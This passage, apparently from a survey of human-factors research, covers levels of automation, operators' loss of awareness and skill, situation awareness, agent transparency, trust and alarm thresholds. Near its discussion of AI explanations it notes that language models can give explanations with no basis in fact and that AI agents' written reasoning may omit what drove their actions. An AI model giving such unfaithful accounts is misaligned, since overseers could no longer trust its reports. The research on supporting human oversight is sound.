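9. It acts, and informs the person only if its own program calls for that.
10. It decides and acts without regard to the person.

The most important change for human control comes between steps 5 and 6. If an operator is too distracted or overloaded to respond, the action doesn't happen at step 5 but goes ahead at step 6.

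A designer applies the model in rounds, first choosing which stages to automate and a provisional level of automation for each. The designer then judges the design by four primary criteria about the operator: mental workload, situation awareness, complacency (checking a machine too little because it usually works) and loss of skill. If the design does badly on one, the designer changes a level and tries again. If it passes, the designer applies the secondary criteria, mainly how reliable the automation is and how serious the consequences of a wrong decision or action would be. *Designing automation for human use* (Parasuraman, 2000) adds how easily the automation fits in with other systems. If the design fails on these secondary criteria, the designer starts again from the beginning.

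A device that helps drivers avoid hitting the car ahead can work in four stages. In the first, radar and a camera measure that car's distance and speed. In the second, a computer works out the time to impact, which is four seconds if the gap is 40 metres and closing at 10 metres a second. In the third, the device selects a response, such as braking or steering, and in the fourth it applies the brakes. A simple warning aid automates the first two stages almost completely and leaves the last two to the driver.

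This design does fairly well on the primary criteria. The driver's workload hardly changes, and daily driving keeps the driver's braking skill in use. Awareness should improve because the sound directs attention to the hazard, unless drivers become complacent, relying on the sound and looking elsewhere. On the secondary criteria, the designer can set the device to warn early and accept some false alarms, because a false alarm is mostly a nuisance while a missed hazard can kill, but not so many that drivers switch it off.

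Suppose the designer now adds automatic braking. A false alarm becomes dangerous, since a car that brakes hard for a shadow may be hit from behind. The device should need stronger evidence to brake than to beep, and should wait until the driver has almost no chance of avoiding the crash. By then the driver has no time to approve the braking, as step 5 would require. The FAA, the American aviation regulator, makes a similar exception in its 2003 design standard, under which automation should not overrule users unless they have too little time to decide.

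If the designer goes further and has the car steer and keep its distance all the time, the driver has little left to do but watch. Under the model, the designer should ask how this affects workload and awareness, but only experiments can answer that, and their results differ. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, note that some studies find an unsuitable workload in partly automated cars, while others find about the same workload as in manual driving. Findings on how much more drivers look away from the road are also mixed.

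### The ironies of automation

A driver who only watches is in much the same position as the plant operators and pilots whom Bainbridge (1983) wrote about in *Ironies of Automation*. Designers who consider the operator unreliable try to remove the operator from the system, but they leave the operator with the tasks they don't know how to automate. These tasks are an arbitrary collection, often with little support, and include monitoring the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

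Operators who take over from a machine need skills that fade without use. An experienced operator changes a plant's output smoothly with a few actions, whereas a novice overshoots and makes it oscillate. Bainbridge argues that an experienced operator who has spent a long time monitoring may have become a novice again. Such an operator also finds the instruments harder to interpret, because a swinging needle may mean that the plant is faulty or just that the last correction was too large. Operators take over when something has already gone wrong, so they need to be more skilled and less busy than usual.

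The operator also needs to know what the plant has been doing. Bainbridge reports that manual operators came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. In that time they made predictions and decisions that would help them later. Someone who has to step in without warning lacks these, and must act on minimal information until there is time to check and think. A display can show all the current values at once, but the operator still needs time to turn them into an understanding of the plant.

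Monitoring is no easier. Mackworth's vigilance studies showed that even highly motivated people cannot keep watching a source for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. So designers add alarms, and then someone has to notice when the alarms fail. Some managers make operators keep a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Bainbridge sees a more fundamental problem in supervising a computer's decisions. Engineers install the computer because it decides faster than a person and weighs more factors, so the operator cannot check in real time that it is following its rules correctly. At best the operator can judge whether its decisions look acceptable. If the engineers chose the computer because human judgment was not good enough for the job, it is unclear why that judgment should prevail when the operator and the computer disagree.

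Automatic control can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it. *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) describes a Boeing 747 that was gradually losing an engine over the Pacific. The crew did not notice because the autopilot was compensating. When the compensation ended, the jet fell thousands of feet before the crew recovered it.

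Better displays are the standard remedy of the information-processing view, but Bainbridge doubts them for two reasons. First, if the computer almost never fails, operators will not watch a screen that shows the correct value of each variable beside the actual one. A computer that can calculate the correct values can also compare them with the actual ones and sound the alarm itself. Second, memory research suggested that people remember material better the more they have to work out its meaning. Operators who take in a perfect display without effort may therefore learn little about how the plant works, which they need to know when an unfamiliar fault occurs. The best display for their current task may then leave them less prepared for a later emergency. Bainbridge offers this second argument as speculation, and grants that such a display would always help with fast reactions.

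She suggests that operators control the plant by hand for a short time in each shift, or train on simulators. Nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so the training should teach general strategies. Where people must follow a computer's decisions in detail, the computer has to reach them by methods and at a speed that people can follow, even if that is technically less efficient. Engineers should not build a plant that can fail disastrously within seconds unless they can build a reliable automatic response. The most successful systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least experience of intervening. It is hard to persuade a manager of this when the automation was bought to save on operators, and the same difficulty now arises with AI agents.

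Bainbridge supported her argument with scattered studies and did not measure how large these effects are. Some operators seem to have agreed with her, however. At one automated plant, managers had to be present on the night shift, or the operators would switch the process to manual.

### Out of the loop

The "out-of-the-loop problem" is the loss of awareness and skill in operators who watch a machine do a task instead of doing it themselves. Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The out-of-the-loop performance problem and level of control in automation*, tested it by having an expert system, a program that applies rules drawn from specialists' knowledge, take over a navigation task. They varied how much control the operator kept, then made the system fail.

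After the failure, low situation awareness was associated with slower decisions. How much awareness operators lost depended largely on how much control they had kept. Endsley and Kiris considered several explanations, including poor vigilance, complacency and changes in the feedback operators receive, and concluded that the most likely cause was the shift from active to passive processing. Adding facts to the screen would therefore not fix the problem, because two operators who see the same facts could still differ in what they understand if one has to reach a decision and the other only has to follow along.

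Kaber and Endsley looked for a division of work that would keep the operator involved. They split a task into monitoring, generating options, selecting one and implementing it, and assigned each part to the person, the computer or both. This gave ten levels between manual control and full automation. Thirty students played a simple game in which coloured boxes of different sizes drifted towards the centre of a screen. The students had to eliminate the boxes before they got there, but there were always too many, so they needed a strategy. In two of the four ten-minute trials, the automation handed the whole task back to the students three times, for a minute each time. In the other two, the experimenters froze the screen at random moments and asked the students what was going on and what would happen next.

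The students dealt with the most boxes when they did all the planning and the computer helped only to carry out the plans. They dealt with fewer when the computer also helped to generate strategies, possibly because sharing that job overloaded them. However, the number of boxes that reached the centre was highest under manual control and fell as the level of automation rose, so by that measure more automation was better. A designer therefore has to decide which failure matters more before looking for the best level of automation. The results also may not apply to a crew running a refinery, since they come from students catching boxes.

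Handing work to a machine frees operators' capacity for other tasks, as the information-processing view predicts. In *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014), twelve professional pilots flew a simulator in which they always did the tracking and monitoring by hand. Depending on the condition, a computer did all of the targeting, found and identified the target but left the pilot to release the weapon, or did none of the targeting. The pilots tracked less accurately when they did all the targeting themselves than in either of the other conditions.

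### Drivers who saw the object and hit it

A defender of the information-processing view can treat the out-of-the-loop problem as another case of missing information. The operator stopped looking, so the designer must get the operator to look again. Trent Victor and colleagues at Volvo tested something close to this idea in three test-track experiments with 106 drivers, published in 2018.

The drivers supervised a car that drove itself very reliably for about half an hour. Then the vehicle in front moved out of the lane and revealed a stationary car or a garbage bag, and the driver had to intervene. Reminders had kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, but 21 of 76 drivers (28%) still hit the object while looking at it. Explicit instructions about the system's limits and the driver's responsibility did not prevent these crashes either.

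Victor and his colleagues attribute these crashes to a mismatch of expectations. The drivers saw the object but did not grasp that they had to act, presumably because the car had dealt with everything until then. They did not know that the car would not brake this time. A display could have told them only if the car could detect its own failure, and a car that could do that in time could brake instead. The designers could tell the drivers beforehand only that the system had limits and that they must supervise it, and for more than a quarter of the drivers this was not enough.

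However, it was enough for most of the others, which supports informing people. People on a test track may also assume that the experimenters would keep them safe, which could make them slower to step in than on a public road.

### Where the losses grow

Single experiments like these leave open how general the pattern is. In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens, Huiyang Li and Dietrich Manzey combined 18 experiments, each of which had compared at least two degrees of automation. Within each experiment, they ranked manual work lowest and ranked a design higher if it automated a later stage, more stages, or the same stage at a higher level, meaning that the machine had more authority. They had no way to rank a high level at an early stage against a low level at a late one, but no experiment had compared such a pair.

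They then ranked the results and calculated Kendall's tau, which measures how closely two rankings agree. It is +1 if every increase in automation goes with a higher result, −1 if every increase goes with a lower one, and about 0 if there is no consistent relation. Few of the original papers reported effect sizes, so tau shows how consistently a result rises or falls with automation, not by how much.

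| Measure | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it fails | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as operators rate it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation tends to improve routine work and reduce workload, but it also tends to leave operators less aware of the situation and worse at taking over. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, after the saying that taller trees fall further. Of these effects, only the improvement in routine work is strong. Situation awareness fell in five experiments, did not change in four, and rose in two. In one of those two, reported by Endsley and Kaber (1999) in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, reported workload also rose with automation.

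The losses seemed to grow most where the machine goes from analysing information to choosing the action. In six experiments that compared designs on either side of this boundary, tau was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a failure. The second figure is less certain, because only two of the six experiments measured performance after a failure. The researchers favour the explanation that choosing an action oneself keeps the situation in mind, much as people remember words better if they produced them than if they only read them. By this reasoning, a collision aid that warns the driver is much safer to rely on than one that usually decides when to brake.

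The meta-analysis also weakens the popular advice that a medium degree of automation is best. Each increase in automation seemed to add some risk, so no degree brought benefits without added risk. The researchers recommend that, where it matters that operators can take over, they should keep some part in choosing and carrying out actions. They found no relation between clearer displays of what the automation was doing and smaller losses, but with so few experiments they could easily have missed one.

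### The dispute over levels

Sidney Dekker and David Woods object to dividing functions between people and machines. In a passage that de Winter and Dodou quote, they say this rests on the "false idea that people and computers have fixed strengths and weaknesses". Using a computer's strength creates new work, with new strengths and weaknesses that designers often fail to foresee, rather than filling a gap in the person and leaving the rest of the job unchanged. Pilots who use an autopilot, for example, also have to work out what it may be masking. Dekker and Woods therefore want designers to stop asking who does what and ask how to make the machine a good "team player" that coordinates its work with people's.

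Parasuraman and colleagues accept much of this. They write that automation changes human activity as well as replacing it, and their primary criteria are meant to identify such changes. The disagreement is about whether a designer can predict the changes from the stage and level of the automation. De Winter and Dodou side with those who think so, arguing that theories of teamwork give no definite answer about whether to automate a function and are hard to prove wrong. They have a point, since an engineer has to decide who or what will control the braking, but a definite answer is useful only if it is usually right.

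David Kaber, who helped develop the ten-level scheme tested with the coloured boxes, later questioned whether such levels predict performance well enough to guide design. Jamieson and Skraaning largely agreed in their reply. They want researchers to study the problems that designers of real control rooms face instead of constrained, artificial tasks. They think models of automation based on human information processing may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, and they find the gap between prediction and observation frustrating. They also agree with Kaber that the results of automation probably depend on more than how people process information.

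The 2014 meta-analysis gives this criticism some support. All but four of its 18 experiments used students as participants. In one of those four, Ulla Metzger and Raja Parasuraman tested air traffic controllers, and the degree of automation had no consistent effect on any measure, including performance after the automation failed. Onnasch and her colleagues found no sign that expertise changed the overall pattern, but only three experiments used experts, which is too few to rule out an effect.

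Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, replied that designers can both simplify and elaborate the trade-off model, which would address some of Kaber's concerns. The boundary between analysis and choice is one simplification that designers could use without placing a system on a ten-point scale. They could use it to predict where trouble is likely, but not how much to expect in a particular refinery or cockpit. Kaber and his supporters doubt that the model can predict that amount.

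Sheridan, who co-authored both the original scale and the 2000 model, was more pessimistic than Wickens. In a comment quoted in EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*, he argued that a science of dividing functions between people and automation may be unachievable, and that designing large systems would remain mostly a matter of "experience, art, and iterative trial and error".

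If so, designers have to test the system they mean to use to find out how its automation affects operators. The FAA's standard already requires them to test it before introducing it, in a realistic setting with representative users, and with the automation both working and failing. It also requires that users keep an active and meaningful part in the work at every level of automation, because they cannot stay aware of a system's state by passively watching it.

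## What counts as the right information?

Before designers can test whether users stay aware of a system's state, they have to decide which facts users should know and how users should interpret them. Most designers start from the engineer Mica Endsley's definition of situation awareness.

### Three levels of awareness

Endsley's 1988 definition divides situation awareness into perception (level 1), understanding (level 2) and projection (level 3). A plant operator reaches level 1 by reading the coolant gauge correctly, level 2 by working out that the coolant is falling because of a leak, and level 3 by predicting that it will reach the safety limit in ten minutes.

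Failures at different levels need different remedies. If the operator never looked at the gauge, moving the gauge may help. If the operator looked but did not connect the reading with a leak, the designer has to show how the readings relate to each other, or train operators to recognize the relationship. The drivers in Victor's experiments who hit an object they were looking at seem to have failed at level 3.

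All three levels describe what a person knows, but not what the person then decides to do. In *Information Warfare*, See and Kuperman (1997) reviewed 17 models of human information processing, including Endsley's, for the US Air Force and compared them with a military decision cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. The models contributed mainly to observing and orienting, and See and Kuperman called those contributions "disappointingly minor". None gave an effective account of deciding or acting. The review is old, but an operator who perfectly predicts the coolant's fall can still choose the wrong response.

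### From goals to a list of facts

Almost any fact about a situation could be relevant, so designers need a way to narrow them down. Endsley recommends goal-directed task analysis in *Determining SA Requirements*. The analyst identifies the goals an operator must achieve, then the decisions each goal requires, and then the information each decision requires. Analysts usually interview experienced operators and ask about their goals rather than their equipment, because a list of what operators look at now would reproduce the gaps in the present display.

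Suppose that one person supervises four drones searching a valley for a missing hiker. One branch of the analysis might look like this:

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Goal | Search the whole valley before dark |
| Sub-goal | Get every drone home safely |
| Decision | Should drone 3 finish its strip of the valley or turn back now? |
| Level 1 information | Drone 3's charge and position, the wind, and how much of the strip is left |
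| Level 2 information | The charge needed to fly home, and how many minutes of searching that leaves |
| Level 3 information | The charge on landing if drone 3 finishes the strip, and whether another drone could finish it before dark |

Say drone 3 has 30% of its charge left and uses 2% a minute. The flight home against the wind takes 8 minutes, which uses 16%, and the rules require the drone to land with at least 10%. That leaves 4%, enough to search for another 2 minutes, but the strip needs 5. An operator who sees only "30%" has to work this out, possibly for four drones at once. A display that reads "2 minutes to spare" gives the level 2 information directly.

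Real lists of what an operator needs to know are much longer. For *A Decomposition of UAV-Related Situation Awareness*, Drury, Riek and Rackliffe (2006) watched and interviewed drone operators and flew four drones of their own. Their list covers the drone's position relative to the ground, other aircraft and any targets, where it will be soon, the weather around it, its health, and its progress on the mission. The operator should also know how the drone is programmed to behave. For example, if an operator loses contact with a drone and sees it go off course, knowing that it is programmed to fly home when contact is lost lets the operator guess where it is going. People in other roles need less. An air traffic controller needs to know exactly where the drone is, but usually doesn't need the details of its mission.

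In *A Study on Human-Swarm Interaction*, Wattearachchi, Lakshika and colleagues (2025) carried out a full analysis for a person who uses a tablet to help 20 simulated robots find a target and avoid dangerous areas. Even for this five-minute game, the analysis produced 25 information requirements, and the positions of all the working robots count as only one of them.

A display can include everything on such a list and still serve the operator badly. According to *FleetScape* (2026), many interfaces for drone fleets spread information across separate camera feeds, status panels and flat maps. The operator has to combine these into one picture and mentally rotate views to steer a drone that is facing another way. This leaves level 2 almost entirely to the operator.

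### Stopping the simulation

Experimenters use the same list to write the questions for the best-known test of situation awareness, the situation awareness global assessment technique (SAGAT). They interrupt a simulation to ask the questions, as Kaber and Endsley did in the game with the coloured boxes, and blank the screens while the operator answers. In the hiker search, they might ask which drone has the least charge, which drones cannot finish their strips, and where drone 2 will be in a minute. They then compare the answers with the actual state of the simulation.

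Stopping a task might change how people do it, but *Measurement of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* (Endsley, 1995) reported two studies that found no such disturbance. Still, nobody can freeze a real aircraft or emergency. *Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals* (Smith, 2025) explains that researchers have therefore looked for measures that need no interruption, including signals from the operator's body.

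Wattearachchi and colleagues used the freezing technique with 31 participants. Each did six tasks, marking dangerous areas on a map and swiping to push nearby robots towards the target. The experimenters stopped each task twice and asked 28 questions in all. In the second round of tasks, participants who answered better tended to get their robots closer to the target. The rank correlation between score and the robots' remaining distance was −0.61, where −1 would mean that a better score always went with a shorter distance. It was about as strong for questions about perception (−0.64) and projection (−0.60), but weaker for comprehension (−0.32).

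These figures probably overstate the relationship, since the researchers focused on the second round partly because it had more significant correlations. Causation could also run the other way, because it is easier to say where the robots are once most of them have gathered around the target. With moving hazards, the median distance worsened from 2.4 to 9.5 metres between the rounds, while overall awareness scores did not change significantly.

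The participants also rated their own awareness on a scale that adds a person's understanding of the situation to their available attention, then subtracts the demands of the situation. People who knew more tended to rate themselves lower (the correlation was −0.51), although Wattearachchi and colleagues interpret the result as showing that they felt more aware. Perhaps the people who noticed how complex and unstable the situation was also reported heavier demands, which lowers the score. Self-ratings had no significant correlation with performance, so a designer should be wary of relying on operators who say they feel well informed.

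Scores from frozen simulations have limits too. Because the screen is blank during the questions, the scores measure what operators remember, and operators may not need to remember what they could find at a glance. A single score can also hide a dangerous gap. In an example from Drury and colleagues, an operator knows exactly how high a drone is above the ground but not that it is about to hit another drone. High scores don't guarantee good results, either. Wattearachchi and colleagues cite a study in which a new fighter aircraft improved pilots' awareness but not their mission results, partly because the pilots had not yet fully adapted their tactics to what they now knew.

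### What to know about the machine

An operator who supervises automation also has to know when to rely on it. In 1995 the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* ran aground after its automated navigation system malfunctioned and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours without the crew intervening. Some paper mill operators made the opposite mistake and rejected automatic controllers that would have helped them. Lee and See, in *Trust in automation*, use both cases to argue that designers should aim for appropriate trust rather than greater trust. They define trust as the attitude that an agent will help achieve a person's goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable.

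They identify three kinds of information on which people can base this trust. Purpose is what the designers built the machine to do, and whether the operator is using it for that. Process is how the machine works and whether its method suits the task. Performance is how reliable, predictable and capable it is. The searchers in the valley might have a drone whose purpose is to find people in open country. Its process is detecting body heat, and its performance is good at night but poor on sun-warmed rock. An operator who knows only that the drone finds 90% of people would not know that it is a bad choice for searching a cliff at noon.

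Trust is well calibrated when it matches what the machine can do. It can still be too coarse if a large change in the machine's ability barely changes the operator's trust. The operator may also trust the wrong part of the machine, for example by extending well-founded trust in the drone's navigation to its heat sensor.

Researchers at the US Army Research Laboratory combined these ideas with Endsley's levels. Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, define transparency as the quality of an interface that helps an operator understand an agent's intent, performance, plans and reasoning. They divide the information into three levels, which a drone's proposal to turn back can illustrate:

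- Level 1 is the agent's current state, goals and proposed action. Drone 3 is at 30% charge and proposes to fly home now.
- Level 2 is its reasoning and the constraints it took into account. The flight home against the wind will take 16%, and it has to land with 10%.
- Level 3 is what it expects to happen, how likely that is and how uncertain the prediction is. It should land with 14%, or less if the wind strengthens.

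Endsley's levels build on one another, but an operator can sometimes skip a level of transparency. An operator in a hurry may need only the proposed action and its likely result. *Model-Driven Requirements for Humans-on-the-Loop Multi-UAV Missions* (2020) describes another way to save time, which is to have drones explain a decision when the operator asks. The explanation contains the decision, the information the drone had at the time, and the reason in terms a person can understand. This keeps the screen clear, but the operator must first suspect that something needs explaining.

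*Agent Teaming Situation Awareness (ATSA)* (2023) criticises the model for describing what operators should know about the agent but not what information the agent needs about them. In Drury and colleagues' scheme, by contrast, the drone also needs the operator's commands and any constraints on carrying them out. If the operator has told one drone to avoid a nature reserve, the others may need that information too.

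Chen and colleagues did not expect transparency to always increase trust, because showing that an agent is unreliable should make people trust it less. They did expect more information to increase workload, unless the interface took over some of the work by calculating projections or combining facts into one graphic. On their account, transparency works if operators accept more of the agent's correct suggestions and reject more of its incorrect ones. If operators just accept more suggestions of both kinds, the display might be persuasive without helping them tell correct suggestions from incorrect ones.

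### Experiments with transparent agents

The most cited test of the model is *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016), in which 30 participants managed a mixed group of unmanned vehicles on missions such as guarding a coastline. For each mission, an agent recommended one plan and offered a second as a backup. In three of every eight missions, the backup was better in light of information that the participants had and the agent lacked. Every participant used three displays. The simplest showed the basic plan, the next added the agent's reasoning, and the fullest added projected outcomes and uncertainty.

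Correct acceptances and correct rejections both rose by a little over a tenth when the display included the agent's reasoning. Adding projections and uncertainty hardly changed correct acceptances but raised correct rejections by a similar amount. Participants did not take longer to respond, and Mercado and colleagues concluded that transparency brought benefits "without additional costs". The improvement makes sense in this task because participants could compare the agent's reasons with information of their own and see what it had missed. Operators with no independent source of information could not make that comparison.

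Disclosing uncertainty may affect trust differently from performance. *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (2017), from the same line of research, describes two studies in which greater transparency improved performance and raised trust, but trust stopped rising when the interface also showed uncertainty. This fits Chen and colleagues' aim of calibrating trust. In a related evaluation, *Intelligent Agent Transparency* (2016), an interface seemed less usable when it displayed uncertainty, but people performed better and relied more on its key parts. Like self-ratings of awareness, people's stated preferences may lead a designer to choose the wrong display.

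The effect of transparency on workload varies. The 2017 report found that transparency did not have to increase workload. *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (2025), a review, notes that in tests of two military systems based on the model, transparency improved performance and trust but in some conditions increased workload and slowed decisions. Operators have to read whatever the designer adds, so the effect should depend on whether the new information replaces other work or only adds to it.

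Giving people more information can also lead them to accept a machine's suggestions when they shouldn't. In a 2016 experiment by Julia Wright and her colleagues, participants guided a convoy of three vehicles while an agent suggested route changes, about a third of which were wrong. One group saw only the suggestions, a second also saw the agent's reasons, and a third saw the reasons and how old the information behind them was. The second group performed better than the first and showed less automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine instead of checking other evidence. The third group performed worse than the second and showed more automation bias. One explanation is that participants didn't know how much weight to give information such as an hour-old report of fog, and may have deferred to the agent because they were unsure.

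Most of these participants were students or other people new to the task. Gyrid Skraaning and Greg Jamieson tested transparency with licensed operators in a nuclear control-room simulator. In results published in 2021, operators benefited from displays that showed what the automatic controls of individual components were doing, but the benefit did not carry over to a system that automated more of the operators' work. This limits how far the drone-planning findings can be generalised. A few symbols can show what a valve controller is doing, but a display would have to show much more for a system that carries out whole procedures, and the operator has less reason to follow each step.

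In 2022 Koen van de Merwe, Steven Mallam and Salman Nazir reviewed 17 controlled experiments on transparency and found an overall trend towards better awareness and performance. Workload did not generally increase when people supervised agents or responded to their proposals. But results varied with the task, the type of agent and how well designers had integrated the new information into the existing display. The evidence therefore supports showing an agent's reasoning to someone who has to accept or reject a proposal, especially if that person has information the agent lacks. It gives much less support to a general rule that more disclosure is better.

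### Explanations from AI systems

Designers of AI systems have less evidence of this kind. Alarcon and Capiola (2025), in *Explicating the trust process for effective human interaction with artificial intelligence*, cite research which found that less than 1% of studies of explainable AI involve users. The rest assess explanations without examining how people use them.

Alarcon and Capiola apply Lee and See's three kinds of information to AI. Explanations of a system's safety and accuracy cover its performance, explanations of its data and rationale cover its process, and explanations of responsibility and impact cover its purpose. Alarcon and Capiola also distinguish between the machine's explanation, the user's interpretation of it, and the user's resulting understanding. A deep neural network could output a complete and correct account of how it reached an answer, but the account would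 include so many internal connections that an operator could not interpret it or learn anything useful from it. Developers therefore use simplified explanations, often generated afterwards by a separate method.

An explanation may also be false. The drone planners in the transparency experiments displayed reasons that the experimenters had written to match the task, but language models can produce explanations with no basis in fact. Son and Bolton (2025), in *Towards a Signal Detection Based Measure for Assessing Information Quality*, propose a way to measure this for systems that recommend films. They check each statement in an explanation for whether the film has the feature mentioned and whether the user likes that feature. They calculate how well the system distinguishes true statements from false ones, where 0.5 means no discrimination and 1 means perfect discrimination. A system that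 mentions 80% of the features it should and 20% of those it shouldn't would score 0.875.

This measures whether the statements are true, but not whether they were the reasons for the recommendation. A service could promote a film because the studio paid for it and truthfully explain that it stars an actor the user likes. The difference hardly matters when choosing a film, but it matters far more to an operator trying to predict what a system will do next, and especially to one supervising AI agents whose written reasoning leaves out what drove their actions.

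### Is situation awareness a circular idea?

Some critics object to situation awareness, the concept on which the whole method rests. In 1995 the American psychologist John Flach warned that it can lead to circular reasoning, in which an investigator says that a crew responded badly because they had lost situation awareness, then cites the bad response as evidence that they had lost it. Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel took the criticism further in 2004, calling concepts of this kind "folk models". They argued that these replace one broad label with another instead of describing a mechanism, and are so vague that no evidence could refute them. For instance, saying that the crew of Flight 401 had lost situation awareness does not explain why they failed to notice that their aircraft was descending.

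Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied in 2008 that situation awareness can be measured separately from performance, because an experimenter can compare an operator's beliefs with the actual situation before anyone knows how the task will turn out. Either can be good without the other, since the fighter pilots knew more but achieved no more, and an operator who knows nothing may succeed by luck. The three researchers also pointed to many experiments in which measures of awareness, workload and trust had helped to predict or diagnose how people performed. If situation awareness were an unfalsifiable concept, studies of it would not have produced results like the weak correlation for comprehension in the robot study.

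The reply works for experiments in which someone writes the questions beforehand. It doesn't help accident investigators, who usually have no record of what the crew believed and have to infer it from what the crew did. Researchers can reason in the same circular way. Drury and colleagues note that some have inferred good awareness from a correct result. Wattearachchi and colleagues come close to this when they conclude that the robots' distance from the target is a reliable indicator of awareness. Anyone who measured awareness by results couldn't test whether it improves performance, because they would have made that true by definition.

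The appeal to the actual state of the situation is also weak because it doesn't establish which facts count. There are countless facts about a valley, from the charge in each drone to the number of trees, and an operator can be right or wrong about any of them. Someone has to choose among them, and in practice the choice comes from the task analysis.

### What the list leaves out

The analysis starts from goals that people can foresee. Suppose a landslide blocks the path during the search and cuts off the rescuers on foot. The drones have been photographing the slope all afternoon, and their photographs might show the slide beginning and a safe way around it. But the display shows the operator only photographs that may contain a person, because the analyst asked what someone needs to find a hiker. The software may have deleted the rest. Following Sheridan and Hennessy's ideal of providing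 all the information appropriate to the decision at hand, and no more, would have removed what the operator now needs.

A designer could add landslides, fires, floods and lost radio contact to the analysis, but the list would grow while the operator's capacity stayed the same. The designer could instead make all the information available and let the operator search it, but people search selectively. *Data in context* (Müller, Kessler and colleagues, 2021) reviews evidence that people look mostly where they expect to find something, ignore sources that did not help them before and often overlook what they were not looking for. Having more information available can make this worse. A third option, developed in ecological interface design, is to display the physical constraints on the whole system so that operators can work out what an unfamiliar fault means.

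The same problem occurs in ordinary factories. Müller and colleagues describe an operator whose machine packages chocolate bars and often stops. The cause may lie in the machine, the wrapping, the air in the room or the settings of the moulding unit earlier in the line, and which of these matters depends on what else is happening. The operator gets plenty of data about the packaging machine but usually none about the moulding unit, presumably because whoever chose the data thought a packaging operator needed to know about packaging. Some relevant conditions have no sensor, and only a person standing near the machine can perceive them.

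The usual test of awareness would not reveal these gaps, because its questions come from the same analysis as the display. If an experimenter froze the search just after the landslide, the operator could give the charge and position of every drone, predict where each would be in a minute, and get a perfect score.

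## When is the right time to inform or interrupt an operator?

Correct information is useless to an operator who gets it too late to act on it. The operator's time budget runs from when they can first learn of a problem to the last moment when acting still helps. That last moment comes before the accident because machines take time to respond. If the console shows that the coolant will reach its safety limit in ten minutes, and the backup pump needs two minutes to restore the flow, the operator has a time budget of eight minutes.

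Operators use the available time to notice the problem, understand it, decide what to do and act. Suppose this operator takes one minute to notice the alarm, four to trace the leak, one to choose a remedy and one to carry it out, which leaves a minute to spare. If the operator is on the telephone and notices the alarm two minutes later, the remedy comes too late, even though the other steps take no longer. A louder alarm would help in that case, but not if the operator noticed at once and then spent six minutes looking for the leak.

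Designers can also give operators more time to respond by sounding the alarm earlier, but early evidence is usually weaker. A small dip in the coolant reading may mean that a leak is starting or just that the sensor is noisy, so designers have to decide how strong the evidence must be before the alarm interrupts operators.

### How much evidence should set off an alarm?

Signal detection theory, which engineers developed for radar and psychologists took up in the 1950s, can describe the choice of when to alert an operator. It assumes that an observer, human or machine, receives evidence of varying strength. Evidence from normal events and evidence from faults form two overlapping bell curves, with the fault curve higher on the scale. Because of the overlap, any threshold for sounding an alarm produces some misses (faults without an alarm) and some false alarms (alarms without a fault).

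Sensitivity is how well the observer tells faults from normal events. It equals the distance between the peaks of the two curves, in standard deviations:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of faults that set off the alarm, and the false-alarm rate is the share of normal events that do. The function z converts each share into a position on the standard bell curve. The criterion is how much evidence the observer needs before reporting a fault. Lowering it catches more faults but also causes more false alarms, and leaves d′ unchanged. Better sensors raise d′, which can reduce both missed faults and false alarms.

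An alarm that catches 95% of faults and goes off in 2% of normal events has a d′ of 1.645 + 2.054, or about 3.7, which is very good. If 10 out of 10,000 events are real faults, the alarm catches 9.5 of them on average. It also goes off in 2% of the 9,990 normal events, or about 200 times. The operator therefore hears about 209 alarms, and under 5% of them are real.

The alarm performs this badly because faults are rare. If 1,000 of the 10,000 events were faults, 84% of the alarms from the same device would be real. A manufacturer who tests an alarm on equal numbers of faults and normal events will therefore get an excellent result that is a poor guide to what operators will experience.

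The best threshold depends on how common faults are and what each error costs. The alarm should sound when the evidence is at least β times as likely to come from a fault as from a normal event, where

β = (normal events / faults) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

In the example there are 999 normal events for every fault, so the alarm should sound only when the evidence of a fault is strong, unless misses are far worse than false alarms. The table gives the best threshold for the same device under three assumptions about how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm, assuming that the two bell curves are equally wide.

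| A miss costs as much as | Faults caught, out of 10 | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 470 false alarms | 9.5 | 200 | 5% |
| 50 false alarms | 8.5 | 39 | 18% |
| 7 false alarms | 6.9 | 7 | 50% |

This device misses three faults in ten when it is set so that half of its alarms are real. Engineers would have to raise d′ to about 4.75 to catch 95% of faults while keeping half of the alarms real.

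The formula treats the penalty for a false alarm as fixed and assumes that someone acts on every alarm. In 1985 Robert Sorkin and David Woods analysed the alarm and the operator as two detectors in a row, and showed that the best threshold for the alarm alone may not be the best for the two together. An operator with other work to do may give each alarm less attention as alarms become more frequent, so making the alarm more sensitive can reduce the number of faults the operator deals with.

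### When most alarms are false

People adjust to unreliable alarms. In 1995 James Bliss, Richard Gilson and John Deaton had participants work on a demanding task while alarms of varying reliability went off. About 90% matched their response rate to the alarms' reliability, answering about half of the alarms when half were true. Most of the others answered nearly all of the alarms or nearly none.

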